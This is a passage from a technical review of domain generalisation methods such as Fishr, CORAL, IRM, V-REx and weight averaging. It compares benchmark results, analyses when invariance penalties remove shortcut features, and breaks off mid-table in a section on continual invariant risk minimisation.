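| Coloured MNIST | 57.8 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
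| Average | 68.7 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average without Coloured MNIST | 70.5 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 69.7 |

With test-domain validation, Fishr had the highest average of the 18 methods. CORAL came second with 69.2%, and Fish, V-REx and AND-mask averaged 69.1%, 68.2% and 67.5%. But three-quarters of Fishr's lead over ERM comes from Coloured MNIST, and the lead there almost disappears with training-domain validation. On the other six datasets, Fishr is about 0.6 points ahead of ERM with either validation method. CORAL's average on those six is 71.0%, practically the same as Fishr's. With training-domain validation, CORAL is ahead overall with 67.5%, and Fish and Fishr tie at 67.1%.

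Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain validation by arguing that anyone deploying a model would label a few examples to check it. That is reasonable, but the same person could also train on those examples, which would no longer be domain generalisation. The results support a small, fairly consistent gain over ERM, clearest on Office-Home and DomainNet.

Some of Fishr's gain comes from the training procedure rather than from matching variances. On the reversed domain of DomainBed's Coloured MNIST, with test-domain validation, Fishr scored 34.0% without the moving average and 58.9% with it. Ramé and colleagues also added a moving average to V-REx, which raised its score from 55.2% to 59.9%. V-REx then averaged 68.6% over the three domains, almost the same as Fishr's 68.8%. On Office-Home, however, Fishr beat V-REx with or without the moving average, by about two points or more.

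IGA benefited even more from Fishr's procedure. When applied to the whole network, it scored 56.9% on Office-Home, far below ERM's 66.4%. Restricting its penalty to the classifier raised this to 67.2%, one point below Fishr. The choice of layer therefore mattered much more than whether the penalty matched gradient averages, as in IGA, or variances, as in Fishr. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers need to adapt to each domain's style of image, so forcing their gradients to match across domains does harm. Using both penalties together gave 68.3% on Office-Home, slightly better than Fishr alone, and 70.7% on Coloured MNIST, about two points better.

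### What one training step needs

All of these methods use labels from every domain in each step. Apart from the gradients that ordinary training already requires, they differ in what each domain must supply for the comparison:

| Method | What each domain supplies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Its risk | One number |
| Fish | A gradient step on a shared copy of the model | One number per model weight |
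| IGA | Its average gradient | One number per model weight |
| AND-mask | The signs of its average gradient | One sign per model weight |
| Fishr | The variance vector of its classifier's gradients | One number per classifier weight |

On PACS, the classifier has seven outputs, each with 2,048 feature weights and a constant, so Fishr's vector has 14,343 entries. On DomainNet, the vector has 706,905 entries, about a third as many as CORAL needs for the same network. As with IRMv1, each site could in principle calculate its part locally.

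V-REx, IGA, AND-mask and Fishr need simultaneous access to the training domains, because the risks or gradients they compare must be computed at the same weights. Fish is a partial exception because it visits the domains in turn, at slightly different weights, but it has to return to all of them in every step. Fishr's moving averages do not remove the need for simultaneous access, because a saved variance vector goes out of date just as a saved CORAL matrix does.

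## Which penalties remove a shortcut: a controlled comparison from 2026

Wang and colleagues examine how a model's use of each feature changes as the penalty weight λ increases, whereas a benchmark score gives a method's accuracy only at the λ selected by the hyperparameter search. The model might stop using a shortcut entirely at some value of λ, or use it less and less without ever dropping it. It might also lose the stable feature along with the shortcut.

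They borrow their approach from Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes, for example, how a magnet's magnetisation falls to zero at a critical temperature. Here λ corresponds to the temperature, and how strongly the model uses a feature corresponds to the magnetisation.

### A model with one feature

The simplest version has one feature x and predicts wθx. The featuriser's weight w controls how much of the feature gets through, and the classifier's weight θ turns it into a prediction. Their product, β = wθ, is how strongly the model uses the feature. Training minimises

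½mβ² − aβ + ½μ(w² + θ²) + ½λγw²

The first two terms are half the squared error, up to a constant. The signal a is the average product of the feature and the label, and m is the average of x². The weight decay μ is an ordinary penalty on large weights. The sensitivity γ measures how much the feature changes between domains, and is zero if it doesn't change.

The model can reach the same β with a large w and a small θ, or the reverse. The cheapest combination costs |β|√(μ(μ + λγ)), so two squared penalties on the weights act like one absolute-value penalty on their product. Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proved this for two equal penalties. An absolute-value penalty pulls β towards zero just as hard when β is tiny, so it can hold β at exactly zero. Minimising over β gives

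|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λγ))) / m

The model therefore stops using the feature at the critical penalty weight

λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

Even with λ = 0, weight decay removes any feature whose signal is no larger than the threshold μ. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) had already described this kind of transition, which occurs where regularisation outweighs the signal.

Suppose μ = 0.1. A shortcut with a = 0.6 and γ = 1 disappears at λ = 3.5, while a stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 survives until λ = 24. Any λ between these values keeps only the stable feature. With m = 1, and treating each feature separately, the formula gives the values of β in the two "quadratic" columns:

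| λ | Shortcut, quadratic | Stable, quadratic | Shortcut, quartic | Stable, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The penalty also shrinks the stable feature, so a λ just above 3.5 is better than one near 24. Sometimes no value of λ removes only the shortcut, because whether a feature remains depends on its signal as well as its sensitivity. If the stable feature had a signal of only 0.2, it would disappear at λ = 3, before the shortcut did.

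The thresholds also depend heavily on weight decay. Reducing μ to 0.01 moves the shortcut's threshold from 3.5 to about 36. With no weight decay there is no threshold, because the model can shrink w and enlarge θ without raising the loss. The same rescaling can lower a CORAL loss.

Training slows near the threshold, which makes the threshold hard to locate in practice. With gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.03, removing 90% of a small remaining trace of the shortcut takes about 1,600 steps at λ = 7 but 29,000 at λ = 3.6. Longer training may therefore remove a shortcut that is still present when training stops. In the one-feature model, Wang and colleagues' predicted step counts were within 0.6% of the measured ones.

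### Why some penalties only shrink a shortcut

The two "quartic" columns of the table replace ½λγw² with ½λγ(wθ)². The formula becomes

|β| = max(0, |a| − μ) / (m + λγ)

which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. The difference comes from how the terms behave when the weights are small. Halving both weights cuts the benefit of using the feature, awθ, to a quarter. It also cuts a quadratic penalty to a quarter, so a large enough λ can outweigh the benefit however small the weights are. But it cuts a quartic penalty to a sixteenth. For small enough weights that penalty is negligible, and the model gains by using the feature a little.

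Full CORAL compares both means and covariances, and comparing means gives it a quadratic part. In each domain, the mean of the featuriser's output is w times the feature's mean, so the squared difference in means between domains is proportional to w². The output's variance is proportional to w², so the squared difference in variances is proportional to w⁴. The original CORAL loss, which compares only covariances, is therefore quartic and has no threshold of its own.

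Fishr is quartic for a similar reason. Each example's gradient for θ is proportional to w, so the variance of these gradients is proportional to w², and the penalty squares the differences between variances. V-REx squares the differences between risks, and near zero those differences are proportional to wθ. For colour alone in the running example, without weight decay, V-REx gives b = 0.7/(1 + 0.04λ), which is 0.14 at λ = 100 and 0.017 at λ = 1,000.

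The V-REx penalty is quartic only if a model that always predicts zero has the same risk in every domain. Otherwise it also contains a quadratic term, which can discourage or encourage the feature.

A finite threshold does not help if the penalty cannot detect the shortcut. Under full CORAL, γ is zero for colour on the coloured digits, so no value of λ removes colour. IGA's penalty is also quadratic, but it responds to changes in a feature's correlation with the label, so in principle it could remove colour at a finite λ.

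### Predictions for IRM, group DRO, DANN and Fish

The IRMv1 penalty is quartic near zero, but its size there depends on the average squared correlation between the feature and the label, not on how much that correlation varies. In the running example, this average is 0.25 for shape and 0.50 for colour, so IRMv1 initially penalises both features. The penalty on shape produces the hump near zero that can trap training.

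Group DRO (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) minimises the worst domain's loss by reweighting the domains. Wang and colleagues predict that it can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut but will not eliminate it if the shortcut still helps under the final weights. With colour alone, group DRO would lower b only from 0.7 to 0.6, the best value for the 80% domain.

The analysis of DANN uses a simplified linear domain classifier. The resulting penalty is quadratic for small weights and then levels off, because enlarging a feature that already reveals the domain does little more to help the classifier. DANN should therefore act more strongly against a shortcut that is just forming than against one the network already relies on.

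Fish's objective can reward large gradients as well as agreement, so training is predicted to become unstable above some finite λ. Wang and colleagues had to end Fish's curves where this happened. However, they optimised the inner product directly, so the result doesn't show that Fish's usual algorithm, which takes small successive steps, also becomes unstable.

### Tests on synthetic data and small networks

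To check the predicted thresholds, Wang and colleagues trained one-feature models at many values of λ and estimated where β reached zero. They tried 52 combinations of data and quadratic penalty, but discarded 24 because the model clearly used the feature at too few points near the transition. The 20 combinations they plot follow the predictions. This supports the formula well in the model it describes, although the check leaves out almost half of the planned cases.

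A harder test put a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features in the same dataset. The four training domains had a setting z of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 or 1.34. With y = ±1 as the label, the features were

stable = 0.6y + noise

shortcut = (0.8 + 0.3z)y + z + noise

At test time, the 0.8 became −0.8. Full CORAL and a penalty on means alone both removed the shortcut and roughly preserved the stable feature over a middle range of λ. V-REx reduced the shortcut gradually, as predicted. However, the shortcut's average changes with z, which gives the penalty on means an obvious signal that the coloured digits do not provide.

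More data widened the useful range. The stable feature has the same true mean in every domain, but its sample means differ by chance, so it still incurs a small penalty. With 256 samples per domain, the stable feature's measured sensitivity was 0.029, compared with about 5.1 for the shortcut. With 8,192 samples, the stable feature's sensitivity fell to 0.0005. Since μ was 0.2, the one-feature formula gives the stable feature a threshold of about λ = 56 with the smaller samples and about 3,000 with the larger ones. Full CORAL and mean matching damaged the stable feature less with the larger samples, as this calculation suggests.

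Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with one to three hidden layers of 32 units on the larger datasets. Quadratic and quartic penalties still behaved differently, but the transitions were more gradual and occurred at larger λ. A deeper network can carry one feature along many paths, so there is no single pair of weights for the penalty to act on. In the deeper networks, quartic penalties sometimes left part of the shortcut in place, or let it grow again at large λ.

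### A corner marker on MNIST

The image experiment used MNIST digits with a quarter of the labels flipped, as in Coloured MNIST, but replaced colour with a bright marker in one corner. The marker agreed with the label 83% to 87% of the time in the four training domains and 15% of the time at test. It appeared on 43% to 57% of the images, depending on the domain, so its mean varied more than its correlation with the label, which again favours mean matching.

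In one version, all four domains contained the same digit images and differed only in their markers. In the other, each domain had its own images, matched so that the digit counts and average appearance were similar. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Because the test labels were noisy, perfect recognition of the shapes would give an AUC of about 0.75. Marker response is the change in the network's output when the marker is added, relative to ERM.

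| Domains' images | Method | λ | Marker response | AUC, true digit labels | AUC, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | Mean matching | 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | Full CORAL | 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |
| Same | V-REx | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
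| Different | V-REx | 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr | 10⁶ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr | 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

(The methods scale their penalties differently, so the values of λ are not comparable between them.)

With identical images, V-REx and Fishr did as well as the quadratic penalties. A shortcut at less than 1% of its original strength hardly matters, so removing a shortcut rather than shrinking it may matter less in practice than in the theory. Covariance-only CORAL kept much of the marker over most of its range, while IRM and IGA damaged digit recognition earlier.

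The results were much worse with different images. Increasing λ for Fishr from 10⁶ to 10⁷ almost removed the marker response, but it made the network worse at recognising digits, and the test AUC did not improve. V-REx kept 9% of the marker response, which was enough to change the ranking of many images because the differences between digit scores had also shrunk. Full CORAL and mean matching varied even more between runs. Group DRO kept a substantial marker response, as predicted. For DANN, no range of λ reliably removed the marker response and preserved the digits.

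The version with different images in each domain is much closer to real applications. But it also had only 10,840 training images per domain, compared with 43,370 in the other version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mismatched images from the effect of smaller samples.

### Two unstable features that are stable in combination

A lesion's brightness and the brightness of the surrounding tissue may both depend on a hospital's scanner, while the contrast between them does not. Wang and colleagues built a similar case with two features:

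x₁ = 0.6y + z + noise

x₂ = −z + noise

The first two features each change with the domain, but z cancels in their sum. A model that gives them equal weight can therefore predict the label without depending on the domain. A third feature is an ordinary shortcut.

Penalties that treated each feature separately suppressed the shortcut but also destroyed the useful combination. A penalty proportional to (β₁ − β₂)² + β₃² preserved the combination because the first term is zero when β₁ and β₂ are equal. The quartic form has an advantage here because it applies to the final weights β. The quadratic form applies only to the featuriser's weights, so it is zero when these are both 1, even if the classifier's weights are 1 and 2 and the domain's effect no longer cancels.

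These successful penalties relied on advance knowledge of how each feature responds to the domain. No standard method reliably preserved the pair, cancelled the domain's effect and also predicted well at test time.

### Choosing the penalty weight without knowing the sensitivity

The theory describes the end of training for a few features that the researchers have already identified. It does not cover how a network discovers features or how to choose λ without test data. Its formulas are exact only for the simple squared-error model, and for other smooth objectives they are approximations near the threshold. The experiments used Fishr without its moving average or warm-up.

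*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings, peaked at a moderate penalty weight of 0.01 and collapsed at 10. This is consistent with a useful middle range of penalty weights, but a single peak does not show which features the network kept.

Calculating λ_c for an unseen domain requires knowing how each feature can change there. A marker that appears on half the images in every training domain has a measured mean shift of zero, yet it might appear on 90% of images in an unseen domain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data from finitely many training domains cannot uniquely determine the sensitivities without causal knowledge or other assumptions about how the domains arise.

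## Tests on natural shifts and with stronger pretrained models

In natural data, nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts or how much they will change in a new domain, so researchers judge a penalty by whether it beats ERM in unseen domains. Since 2020 they have run such tests on tissue slides, wildlife photographs, videos and text, and with networks pretrained on far more images than DomainBed's networks were.

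### OoD-Bench and WILDS

In their comparison on diversity-shift and correlation-shift datasets, Ye and colleagues also gave each method a ranking score. A method gained a point on a dataset if it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point if it trailed ERM by more than that. MMD scored +2 on the diversity-shift datasets and −1 on the correlation-shift datasets, while V-REx and group DRO each scored −1 and +1. This seems to suggest that the choice of method should depend on the type of shift.

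The scores are weak evidence for that. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so MMD gained a point there for a lead of 0.2 percentage points, although its average over the four diversity-shift datasets was 0.8 percentage points below ERM's. V-REx and group DRO gained their points only on Coloured MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, the two photographic datasets with correlation shift, the only one of the 15 methods to beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error was RSC, on NICO, and RSC has no invariance penalty.

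*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring domains, such as hospitals, camera sites and the writers of product reviews. On every dataset, ERM did much worse under the shift than in a comparable test without one. Koh and colleagues also trained CORAL, IRM and group DRO, and chose the penalty weights on a separate validation set. Its shift from the training data was similar, but not identical, to the test set's. This avoids using the test data and can reveal a shortcut that validation on the training domains would miss.

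The table gives results for four of the datasets, with standard deviations across runs in brackets. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then weights all species equally.

| Method | iWildCam (camera sites): macro F1 | Camelyon17 (hospitals): accuracy | Amazon (reviewers): accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | CivilComments (groups mentioned in online comments): accuracy for the worst group |
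|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.0 (1.3) | 70.3 (6.4) | 53.8 (0.8) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| CORAL | 32.8 (0.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 52.9 (0.8) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | 15.1 (4.9) | 64.2 (8.1) | 52.4 (0.8) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | 23.9 (2.1) | 68.4 (7.3) | 53.3 (0.0) | 70.0 (2.0) |

CORAL beat ERM on two of the nine datasets where it ran, and IRM beat ERM on one. Koh and colleagues explain that their software for CORAL and IRM trained the network on extra examples from the small groups in CivilComments, and group DRO also gives those groups more weight, so the large gains on that dataset did not come from the penalties. CORAL's 1.8-point gain on iWildCam is the only gain on a task with new domains.

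Ye and colleagues also tested on Camelyon17, where ERM reached 94.7% accuracy and IRM 95.0%. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and other details of the training also differed from the other study. ERM's accuracy was 24 points lower in that study, and IRM scored 6.1 points below ERM.

### A 2026 comparison and the source of its baselines

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, a June 2026 paper by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, compares methods on four DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation:

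| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| DANN | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 31.6 | 52.2 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 60.8 |
| ERM | DeiT-S/16 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |

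Switching ERM from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S/16, a slightly smaller transformer pretrained on ImageNet, raised its average accuracy by 2.1 points. Fishr's gain over ERM on ResNet-50 was 1.0 point. However, the switch to DeiT-S/16 lowered ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita by 5.2 points.

The paper describes its baselines as "reported or reproduced" without giving the source of each one. Fishr's figures for PACS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet are identical to those that Ramé and colleagues published, so they were probably copied. ERM's figures are not from the same table. Fishr leads ERM by 1.7 points on PACS here, whereas the two tied in Ramé and colleagues' results. This comparison therefore does not independently replicate Fishr's gain.

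The figures for IRM and DANN look too low. With the smaller ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues measured accuracies on Office-Home and Terra Incognita of 63.0% and 42.0% for IRM, and 62.9% and 39.5% for DANN. A larger network should do better, but all four figures in the table are lower. Poor tuning is a likely explanation, so the 7.6-point deficit probably exaggerates the harm done by these penalties.

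A second experiment avoids the problem by using the same network throughout. Nguyen and colleagues add six small subnetworks, called experts, to the DeiT network, and a router sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. Their method, MESSI, matches the features of each class mainly between pairs of domains in which the same expert handles that class. They reason that some useful features are stable in only some domains. Fur colour, for example, may identify an animal in photographs and paintings but be missing from sketches, so matching across all three would discard it.

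On PACS, matching every class across every pair of domains lowered the network's accuracy from 89.1% with no matching to 87.1%. Matching a random selection gave 87.0%, and the learned selection gave 90.9%. The benefit of the learned selection is less certain. It is 1.8 points over the network with no matching, but 4.0 points over a version that removed only the matching term and kept the other training terms, which reached 86.9%.

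Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of training domains on rotated, coloured digits while keeping the total number of images fixed. With a weak penalty, CORAL's test accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with 17. With the strongest penalty, it peaked at 67.7% with 11 domains and fell to 59.8%. They included no ERM curve for comparison, but the steeper fall under the stronger penalty suggests that matching caused part of the drop.

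Real datasets can have far more domains than fit in a single batch. iWildCam has 243 training sites, so each MESSI training step used eight images from each of four random sites. Access to four sites at once, with the selection changing between steps, was enough for training. MESSI reached a macro F1 of 33.2 at new sites, compared with 28.0 and 26.7 for two other mixture-of-experts methods, but again there was no ERM baseline.

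### Letting the data choose the kind of invariance

The right kind of matching depends on how the data arose, as Wang and Veitch showed. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to make the choice automatically. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far the features violate three conditions:

1. The features have the same distribution in every domain for each label, as in class-conditional matching.
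2. The label has the same distribution in every domain given the features, as in IRM.
3. The features have the same overall distribution in every domain, as in DANN and CORAL.

The penalty gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation, because the wrong condition should be hard to satisfy without losing useful information. If the violations are V₁, V₂ and V₃, each condition's weight is proportional to exp(−βVₖ). With violations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and β = 10, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising β during training shifts more weight to the condition with the smallest violation.

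Behnam and Wang froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small network on its features, so that every method started from the same information. Average accuracies in the held-out domains were:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| V-REx | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

IRM is about as accurate as ERM, and V-REx is slightly worse on all three datasets. SaCRL has a larger lead, but the researchers chose its penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, and ERM has no such weight. SaCRL also minimises the loss on the worst half of the training domains, so invariance may not explain the whole gain. When Behnam and Wang trained the entire network and held out the photographs in PACS, ERM reached 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and SaCRL 95.0%. Photographs are the easiest case for a network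 pretrained on ImageNet, so this result does not show whether SaCRL would still beat ERM on sketches when the entire network is trained.

Freezing the network also makes the task much harder. ERM classified 37.6% of the PACS sketches correctly here, against 77.1% for the ResNet-50 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

SaCRL's choices on PACS are difficult to interpret. It chose the second condition when photographs or cartoons were the test domain, and the first when art or sketches were. Any two of these training sets share two of their three styles, so the causes behind the images are unlikely to differ enough to explain the different choices. A statistical test also rejected all three conditions on every split, so SaCRL was choosing the least bad approximation.

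In recent tests, the penalties failed even on Coloured MNIST, the task that suits them best. In Behnam and Wang's version, accuracy in the reversed domain was 27.2% for ERM, 21.3% for IRM, 24.3% for V-REx and 45.2% for SaCRL, all below the 50% expected from guessing. They searched penalty weights from 0.5 to 5, which would be too weak for IRM in the worked example, where its predictions follow colour until λ reaches about 20. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report about 10% for ERM, IRM, V-REx and CORAL. Their method, which trains against a range of plausible test distributions, reached 76%.

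### Gradient reversal on video, sound and text

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested methods that combine several types of input. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and 95 combinations of training and test domains. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these by training-domain validation. They did not test IRM, CORAL or Fishr, but one of the nine methods, JAT, uses gradient reversal as DANN does. It applies the reversal to the features of each input type and to the combined features.

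The table shows average accuracy with all the available input types. The last column is for a model trained on the target domain.

| Task | Domains | ERM | JAT | Best method | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (cooking actions) | Three kitchens | 63.0 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| HAC (actions) | Humans, animals, cartoons | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| HUST motor (machine faults) | Four operating conditions | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
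| Sentiment | Separate video collections | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently best. That is a fair summary of all nine methods together, but JAT beat ERM in all ten averages, by between 0.5 and 4.1 points, with the largest gains on EPIC-Kitchens. The ten include averages from additional tests of the two action datasets with each pair of input types.

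This is the best recent evidence for domain-adversarial training on natural shifts, but it comes from one benchmark, and the tables of averages have no error bars. JAT also never had the highest average. On the motor data, for instance, MOOSA did best. It trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one input type from another.

### Pretraining and weight averaging

Many recent methods combine a strong pretrained network with weight averaging, so their gains may have little to do with invariance. Weight averaging takes the mean of several sets of model weights and uses it as the final model. SWAD averages weights over a stretch of one training run, and chooses the stretch using the loss on validation data from the training domains. Model parameter averaging (MPA) starts averaging after an initial period of training. DiWA averages the weights of models from separate runs. None of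 these averaging calculations compares domains, so they don't need domain labels or simultaneous access to the domains.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on five DomainBed datasets. They started from OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions on about 400 million pairs. Such a network can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

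They first checked whether the pretraining data simply contained pictures similar to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar pretraining image. How similar the two images were only weakly predicted whether a model fine-tuned on the other domains would classify the test image correctly.

A much better measure was the cosine similarity between the network's representations of each test image and of its correct label, computed before any fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for images with very low scores and nearly perfect for those with high scores. The researchers then divided the images at a score of 0.21 and discarded those below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

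| Method | All images | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, no fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains, including the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the pretrained network six points worse. MPA was 8.1 points better than ERM and CORAL 0.5 points worse. CLIPood, the best single method, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and keeps the outputs close to those of the pretrained network. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

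That explanation is incomplete. On the poorly aligned images, MPA scored 4.9 points higher than the original network, so fine-tuning helped there too. These images are also harder in themselves, often because the object is small. Even the model trained on all domains scored 15 points lower on them than on the well-aligned images, though ERM dropped further, by 24 points. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors instead of tuning all the methods equally, and CORAL was the only invariance penalty they tested.

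There is no reason to expect weight averaging to remove a reversed shortcut. Suppose two runs on the coloured digits end with colour weights of 0.65 and 0.75. Their test risks are 2.46 and 2.76, and the averaged model, with a weight of 0.70, has a risk of 2.61. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but the averaged model still relies on colour because every run does.

Changing only the pretrained network can raise accuracy by 11 percentage points. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each of several frozen networks, using ERM on pooled data from PACS. Accuracy was 87.6% with a small version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without captions, and 96.1% with a large version. With a large CLIP network it was 98.6%, so adding a penalty could raise it by at most 1.4 points.

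### Language models and labels that depend on the domain

Zhu and colleagues also tested the penalties on text. In their first experiment, each domain consisted of sentences whose sentiment one person had rated on a five-point scale. The training data contained 59,235 sentences rated by 1,481 people. With BERT, a small language model from 2018, ERM and group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%.

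The penalties were unlikely to help here because raters often disagree about the same sentence. When the best answer changes with the domain, a model that receives only the input can't be right in every domain. For example, suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in half of the domains and 10% of the time in the rest. A model that uses only colour will be right half of the time. If it also receives the kind of domain as an input, it can be right 90% of the time.

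Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower limit on this gain. Let γ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best labels, once the model has the extra information about the domain. Let ε be the probability that two random draws of that information, for the same input, lead to different best labels. The gain is at least γε/2. In the colour example, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 0.2, compared with an actual gain of 0.4.

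Adding each rater's age, region of upbringing and similar details to the text raised BERT's accuracy to 90.5%. The improvement is surprisingly large, because those details would have to explain nearly all the disagreement between individuals. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

The second experiment used the Amazon reviews from WILDS and gave smaller gains. Zhu and colleagues added 20 other reviews by the same person to the input, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Because the model uses unlabelled data from the test domain, this is closer to adaptation than to domain generalisation. They trained a newer language model for this test but took the CORAL and IRM scores from the WILDS leaderboard, where both methods used an older model and scored below ERM. These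 experiments cover small text classifiers and don't show how the penalties would affect a large generative model.

### Which gains other researchers have reproduced

CORAL and IRM appear in enough studies for a rough comparison. The table gives each method's score minus ERM's in the same study, in percentage points.

| Study | Data | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, 2021 version | Seven image datasets | +0.9 | −1.2 |
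| Ye and colleagues | Four diversity-shift datasets | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| *WILDS* | Amazon reviews, 10th percentile | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four image datasets | −1.7 | −7.6 |
| Teterwak and colleagues | Five image datasets, OpenCLIP | −0.5 | not tested |
| Behnam and Wang | Three image datasets, frozen network | not tested | −0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Sentiment ratings, BERT | −0.7 | −1.0 |

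Several of these differences are within the noise, and the image studies share datasets. Still, CORAL's lead in DomainBed does not reappear in any later study in the table, and IRM does worse than ERM in all six studies that tested it.

Several groups have reproduced large gains for IRM and V-REx under one set of conditions. A constructed shortcut varies in strength between the training domains and reverses at test time, and the researchers use labelled test data to help choose the penalty weight. The gains disappear when they use validation data from the training domains instead, and in the tests by Ye and colleagues the gains did not carry over to photographs.

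Weight averaging has a better record on changes in appearance. Teterwak and colleagues, who invented neither SWAD nor MPA, found that both beat ERM on all five datasets. The evidence for Fishr and for gradient reversal on videos is more limited, because Fishr's small lead still rests mainly on its inventors' experiments and JAT's gains need to be replicated outside Dong and colleagues' benchmark.

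## Domains that arrive one after another: continual invariant risk minimisation

Every feature is invariant across a single domain. If a trainer can see only the 80% domain of the running example, the best colour model there (b = 0.6) has no IRMv1 penalty and a risk of 0.64. The shape model with b = 0.5 has no penalty either, but its risk is 0.75, so training with IRMv1 produces the colour model.

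Raising λ makes no difference, because the model with the lowest risk in a domain always has a zero gradient there. That model minimises both terms of the objective, so IRMv1 gives the same result as ERM. With both features available, it has weights of 0.35 on shape and 0.49 on colour, and it is right only 10% of the time in the reversed test domain. Alesiani and colleagues found the same behaviour in a network trained with IRMv1 on 50,000 images from a single domain where colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. Its accuracy was 90.1% in training and 9.7% at test. V-REx, CORAL and Fishr penalise differences between domains, so with only one domain their penalties are zero for every model.

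### Stored summaries and replayed examples

A trainer could save a summary of each domain before its data disappear and compare later domains with it, but the summary describes the old domain at the old weights. Suppose the colour model trains on the 90% domain first, reaches b = 0.8 and saves its risk of 0.36. The table shows the results of a V-REx-style comparison in the 80% domain that follows.

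| Model | Risk in the 80% domain | Squared gap from the stored risk | Risk in the 90% domain at the same weights | True squared gap |
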